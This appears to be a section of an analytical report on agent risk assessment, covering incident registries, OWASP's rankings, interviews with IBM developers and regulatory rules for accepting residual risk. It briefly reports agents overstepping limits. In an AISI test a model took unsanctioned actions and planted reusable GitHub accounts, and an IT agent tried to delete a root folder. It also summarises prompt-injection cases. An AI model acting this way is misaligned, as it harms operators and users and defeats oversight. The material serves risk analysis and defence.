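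The incidents in a collection also depend on who was looking for them. *The Agent Incident Registry* holds 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026, sorted by how each event became known.

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack outside a test | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that a researcher reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
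| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve real harm. If researchers reported another 200 flaws next month, that share would fall to about 27% even though no agent had become safer. A single source can also noticeably affect the share. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 24% involve real harm, but this rises to 31% without the 75 records from Embrace The Red, none of which involve real harm.

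The same problem affects comparisons between designs. In that group of 336, real harm occurred in 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents and 8% of those for agents that need approval. The registry's researchers reject this comparison as evidence about autonomy because only two records in the approval group describe either an attack outside a test or a failure without an attacker, and nearly all the others come from researchers.

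#### Uneven reporting

Vendors decide how much to publish about flaws. Embrace The Red had the impression that AWS would neither issue an advisory about the DNS leak nor request a CVE. Many databases rely on these public identifiers, and a collection built from them would miss a flaw that has none.

Failures are even harder to find when they produce plausible results. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies 22 incident reports from one working agent system, focusing on failures that went unnoticed for this reason. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) drew 695 agent incidents from two large public collections, which rely mainly on media coverage. The reports from that single system would add about 3% to this total. If other operators kept equally careful records, the public count could grow many times over without any change in the agents.

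Collections also differ in what they count as an incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* gives each campaign one record, so hundreds of ClawHub skills from the same attackers count as one incident. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* leaves out cases where an agent caused no actual failure or harm, so it would probably exclude EchoLeak.

Even a careful incident entry may later need to be reclassified. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which model was behind its breach and suspected a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. A cataloguer would reasonably have recorded a criminal attack. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own test had caused the breach. These problems also affect any ranking that draws on incident data, as OWASP's does.

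#### Attackers and products change

Past incident counts would be a poor forecast even if they were complete, because attackers adapt and products get fixed. After ClawHub began scanning skills, attackers padded their files and moved harmful content to outside websites. After AWS replaced its token, the same theft could no longer work. Incident counts can therefore overstate the risk of a repaired product and understate the risk of a new feature with no history.

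The AISI test is unusual because the number of runs is known. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. This rate is not the probability that a deployed agent will take such actions, and it may not be reliable for another round of the same test, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one connected series.

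#### Using incidents to check a risk assessment

A single confirmed case shows that a failure is possible and that a particular control can miss it. For each case, an assessor can ask what would stop the same steps in their own deployment. For the Replit case, the shop would check whether its assistant's database account can delete records, and for the Amazon Q case, whether updates to the assistant install automatically before anyone reviews them.

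Incidents can also reveal gaps in a test programme. The registry's comparison with the InjecAgent benchmark shows that the benchmark's cases cover only three of the registry's twelve types of attack surface, and that every case starts with an attacker. A shop that tested its assistant only on InjecAgent would not find out whether the assistant might delete the order database by mistake.

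## Expert rankings, developer interviews and rules for accepting risk

Incident records are too patchy to rank an agent's risks, so many organisations start from lists that experts have agreed on. OWASP publishes two, one for agents and one for LLM applications in general. An organisation can use a list to decide what to check first, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers make much of that decision through the controls they add or leave out, and official rules give them little help in deciding when they have added enough.

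### How OWASP made its two lists

OWASP released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 after more than a year of work. OWASP (2025) credits over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. A review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the list. OWASP describes the guidance as data-driven but gives no vote totals or incident counts in the announcement, so the list is best treated as expert consensus.

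OWASP changed how it ranks risks for the 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications, released in early August. Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. This time, according to the security company ReversingLabs, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automatic classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. Practitioners' votes count for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

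OWASP (2026) confirms in its announcement that it tested expert opinion against thousands of incidents, but it doesn't give the weights there. The weights come from accounts of the full document by ReversingLabs and in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The project's leaders gave the vote more weight than the incident data because one unusual year of incidents could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They consider a quarter weight for the incident data enough to move an entry when opinion and evidence are far apart.

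A company that deploys an agent needs both lists, because the LLM list covers the model as one component of an application and the agentic list covers it as something that acts. The table shows where the five failure modes appear.

| Failure mode | Entry in the agentic list | Place in the 2026 LLM list |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1, Agent Goal Hijack | 1, unchanged |
| Identity abuse | 3, Identity & Privilege Abuse | No separate entry |
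| Supply-chain compromise | 4, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 4, down from 3 |
| Excessive agency | No separate entry | 3, up from 6 |
| Memory poisoning | 6, Memory & Context Poisoning | Partly under prompt injection |

### Where votes and incidents disagreed

Prompt injection has topped all three editions of OWASP's LLM list. It would have missed the top ten if ranked on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to block injections, so few clean cases reach a public database. Misinformation had the widest gap on the list between the two rankings, near the bottom in practitioners' votes but near the top by incidents. It finished seventh, two places higher than in 2025. The two rankings were close for sensitive information disclosure, which finished second,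 and excessive agency, which finished third.

The explanation for injection is plausible, but the incident data can't be used to test it, and someone could give the same explanation for any risk with few incidents. Uneven reporting of injection flaws could also explain the low number of incidents.

The way incidents are classified may also affect the ranking, since one incident can fit several entries. For example, a prompt injection in an email might cause a leak of customer records. If a classifier files such incidents under sensitive information disclosure, injection will look rare even if it is often the cause. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, describes a diagram in OWASP's document that sorts the ten risks into entry points, amplifiers and impacts. Excessive agency is mainly an amplifier. The numbered list ranks all three kinds together, so it can place a cause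 above or below its own consequence.

Using the published weights to average each entry's ranks in the vote and the incidents also fails to reproduce the order. Injection, which ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, would get 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. An entry that ranked second in both would get 2.0 and take first place. OWASP may have combined scores instead of ranks, so that a large lead in the vote outweighed the incidents, but neither ReversingLabs nor Invicti gives a formula.

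### What a rank can tell an assessor

A rank puts risks in order without showing how far apart they are, and it specifies no time period or attacker. It is therefore not a likelihood or a rating of residual risk. Excessive agency's rise from sixth to third does not mean that it became twice as common, and an entry can fall while its risk grows. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that improper output handling dropped from fifth to tenth because the risks above it became more urgent.

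The list also gives a single ranking for every kind of LLM application. Excessive agency ranks third, but it is nearly irrelevant for a read-only assistant with no tools and may be the main danger for a workflow agent that can make payments.

The practitioner votes and the incident data also measure different things. Practitioners vote on what worries them, which is closer to inherent risk if they are thinking about undefended systems. Incidents happen after any existing controls have failed, so they reflect residual risk across many organisations. A weighted average of the two is hard to interpret as either inherent or residual risk, though it may still be a sensible guide to which risks to read about.

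OWASP's general advice is to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. Steve Wilson, who co-led the project, recommends read-only tools, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a policy check outside the model and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Wilson is also an executive at the security company Exabeam (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*). The advice still agrees with the experiments on restricted designs, except for its reliance on human approval.

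Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that limiting agency is the wrong solution. He argues that an agent needs enough freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, and that nobody can approve behaviour in advance when the agent has not yet generated it. He would focus on detecting failures quickly and adapting. That could work for a mistaken draft or a broken test server, but it is much less convincing for a payment, because the money may be unrecoverable by the time any monitor reacts.

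### What developers put first

Security specialists vote at OWASP. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) instead interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had worked on risks in agents with human users. Their products were most often for customer support, IT or corporate services.

Each developer first completed a questionnaire about which risks were relevant to the product. In an interview of about an hour, the developer ranked five of those risks, chosen at random by the researchers, and explained the order. The developer then drew a bow-tie diagram for one risk that the team had tried to reduce. The diagram puts the risk in the middle, with its causes on one side and consequences on the other. Controls on the causes make the event less likely, and controls on the consequences limit the harm.

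Developers ranked different sets of five, so the study has no overall ranking. Lee and colleagues report how many people raised each concern:

- inaccurate models, whose errors build up over several steps (19 of 35)
- actions that nobody can explain or trace (16)
- leaks of company or personal information (14)
- attacks on, or damage to, connected tools and data (10)
- an agent breaking the rules it was given (8)
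- attackers gaining access to the agent (3)

One team's IT agent had already alarmed the company's security staff by trying to find and delete the root folder, which holds everything on a computer.

The developers' reasons for their rankings mostly concerned the product's success. Fourteen cited the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether people would use it, and 12 serious failures after release. Eleven mentioned legal compliance, and nine mentioned clients' concerns or business aims. Lee and colleagues conclude that wider harms, such as job losses and threats to users' privacy, were secondary. This conclusion is better supported for jobs than for privacy, because 14 developers worried about leaks, partly of customers' data.

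Developers also considered how ready they were to deal with a risk. One gave leaks of proprietary data a high priority because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. Another gave invented tool calls a low priority because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore", especially with larger models. Although the developer did not call it one, the second judgement is a residual-risk rating, and it depends on which model the agent runs.

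### Making agents safer by making them less agentic

Lee and colleagues sort the developers' controls into five strategies. One developer can appear several times in the table, so the counts do not add up to 35.

| Strategy | Controls, with the number of developers who described them |
|---|---|
| Constrain the agent | Predefined workflows or answer formats (15); fewer or narrower tools and reversible actions (8); human confirmation (7); easier tasks (5) |
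| Reduce errors and recover from them | Checks on actions and results (14); retries and self-correction (5); time limits (3) |
| Secure data and tools | Filtering of inputs and outputs (11); access control (9) |
| Prevent misunderstandings with users | Visible sources, steps and warnings (13); help with stating the task (6) |
| Apply established practice | Backups, monitoring, code review and testing (14); careful choice of models and data (9) |

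Many of these controls work by removing the capabilities that made the product an agent. One team replaced an agent that chose its own steps with a predefined workflow. Another never let its agent combine a confidential sales database with Google Search, which removes one way for private data to leak. A third developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." Tests of CaMeL showed the same trade-off. The interviews don't measure how much these controls reduced risk, because they record only what developers said they had done.

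The most common obstacle was the extra engineering work that controls required, which 22 developers mentioned. Twelve said controls made the agent less useful or accurate, and nine said deadlines got in the way. Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because a checking agent or an LLM judge can fail for the same reasons as the agent it checks. Ten had no good way to assess risk, for instance because a legal question had no agreed right answer to test against.

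All 35 interviewees worked for one company and had experience reducing agent risks, so they were probably more aware of risk than most developers. Three of the researchers who coded the interviews were IBM employees at the time, although colleagues from outside IBM took part in the analysis to limit bias.

Fifteen developers said they had limited responsibility for risks that came from another team's component or seemed to belong to someone else. One said an agent's irreproducible results were "basically the organization's responsibility". An organisation in that position needs a named person who can accept or refuse the risk, so that the agent is not released with a risk nobody has accepted.

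### Who may accept the risk that remains

The EU AI Act has the most explicit legal test for accepting risk. Article 9 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that develop them. A provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. Both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

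The Act does not define "acceptable" or supply a numerical threshold. Providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance and that suit the system's purpose, so they have to choose a number where one is appropriate. The Act's reference to overall residual risk is useful for agents because their failures often combine.

Article 9 concerns health, safety and fundamental rights, and it applies to a system based on what the system is for. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses consumers' credit would normally be high-risk, whether it works alone or directs other agents. The shop's email assistant probably would not be. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

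Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, already applies in part. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. Constantin notes that the law governs products, not how customers deploy agents. The reporting duty therefore does not cover the risk a shop creates by giving a sound product too many permissions.

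In the United States, NIST proposed control overlays for AI systems in August 2025. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to a particular use, and the proposal has separate overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems. That is the clearest distinction between agent designs in any of these official documents. An overlay helps an organisation choose controls but does not set a limit on the risk that may remain. In federal agencies, a senior authorising official makes that decision and formally accepts the risk of operating a system.

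In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. It explained that language models don't separate commands from data, as developers can do to prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The NCSC advises designers to limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable, it says, the system may not be a good use for an LLM. Few scoring schemes include the option of not using an LLM; they usually prescribe another control instead.

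Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations assess and limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. The risk assessment covers features such as access to sensitive data, whether the agent can write data as well as read it, and whether its actions are reversible. The assessed risk can therefore differ between designs, but the framework does not give each design a fixed rating.

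Cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK also published joint guidance in 2026, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks, avoid giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

None of these laws and guides sets a numerical limit on an agent's residual risk.

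### Fixed limits or risk appetite

Without an outside limit, whether an organisation accepts a risk depends on its risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take to pursue its aims. One argument for leaving the decision to organisations is that deployments differ. A shop might accept $1,000 a year in wrongly issued refunds if its assistant saves far more in staff time. A legal limit on attack success rates would count an attack that wins a refund the same as one that exposes a whole customer database. It would also reward developers for choosing easy tests, and it could be out of date within months.

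The case for fixed limits is that the person who accepts a risk often does not bear it. A customer whose address leaks had no say in how much risk the shop accepted. The IBM developers mostly ranked risks by their effect on the product, and their employer's interests will not always match those of the people affected. An organisation that sets its own threshold can also raise it when a profitable project exceeds it. Thresholds can differ between organisations too, as they do for the two hypothetical companies in the ARC example.

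Other fields have combined the two approaches. Britain's Health and Safety Executive holds that members of the public should not normally have to tolerate a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 from an industrial hazard, and it treats a risk of one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Regulators could do something similar for agents, but they would need a measurable quantity.

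A performance threshold is also ambiguous unless it is clear whether it applies to each step or to whole tasks. One developer in the IBM study set a minimum performance of 80% for an IT agent, because below that level it would be "actively harming your system". If 80% were the success rate for each step and the steps were independent, the agent would complete a ten-step task only 11% of the time. If it were the rate for whole tasks, one task in five would still fail, and the harm would depend on which tasks failed.

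Rare attacks are even harder to measure. Suppose the shop or a regulator allowed at most a 1% chance a year that any of 500 malicious emails exposes the customer database. Each email could have at most about a 0.002% chance of working. To show that at 95% confidence, testers would need about 149,000 independent attempts with no successes, roughly 200 times as many attempts as Trajectory Labs made.

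A limit on access, such as restricting the assistant's database account to the verified sender's own orders, is much easier to check. A regulator could require such a limit without estimating any probability, but that requirement would also rule out agents whose work needs wider access.
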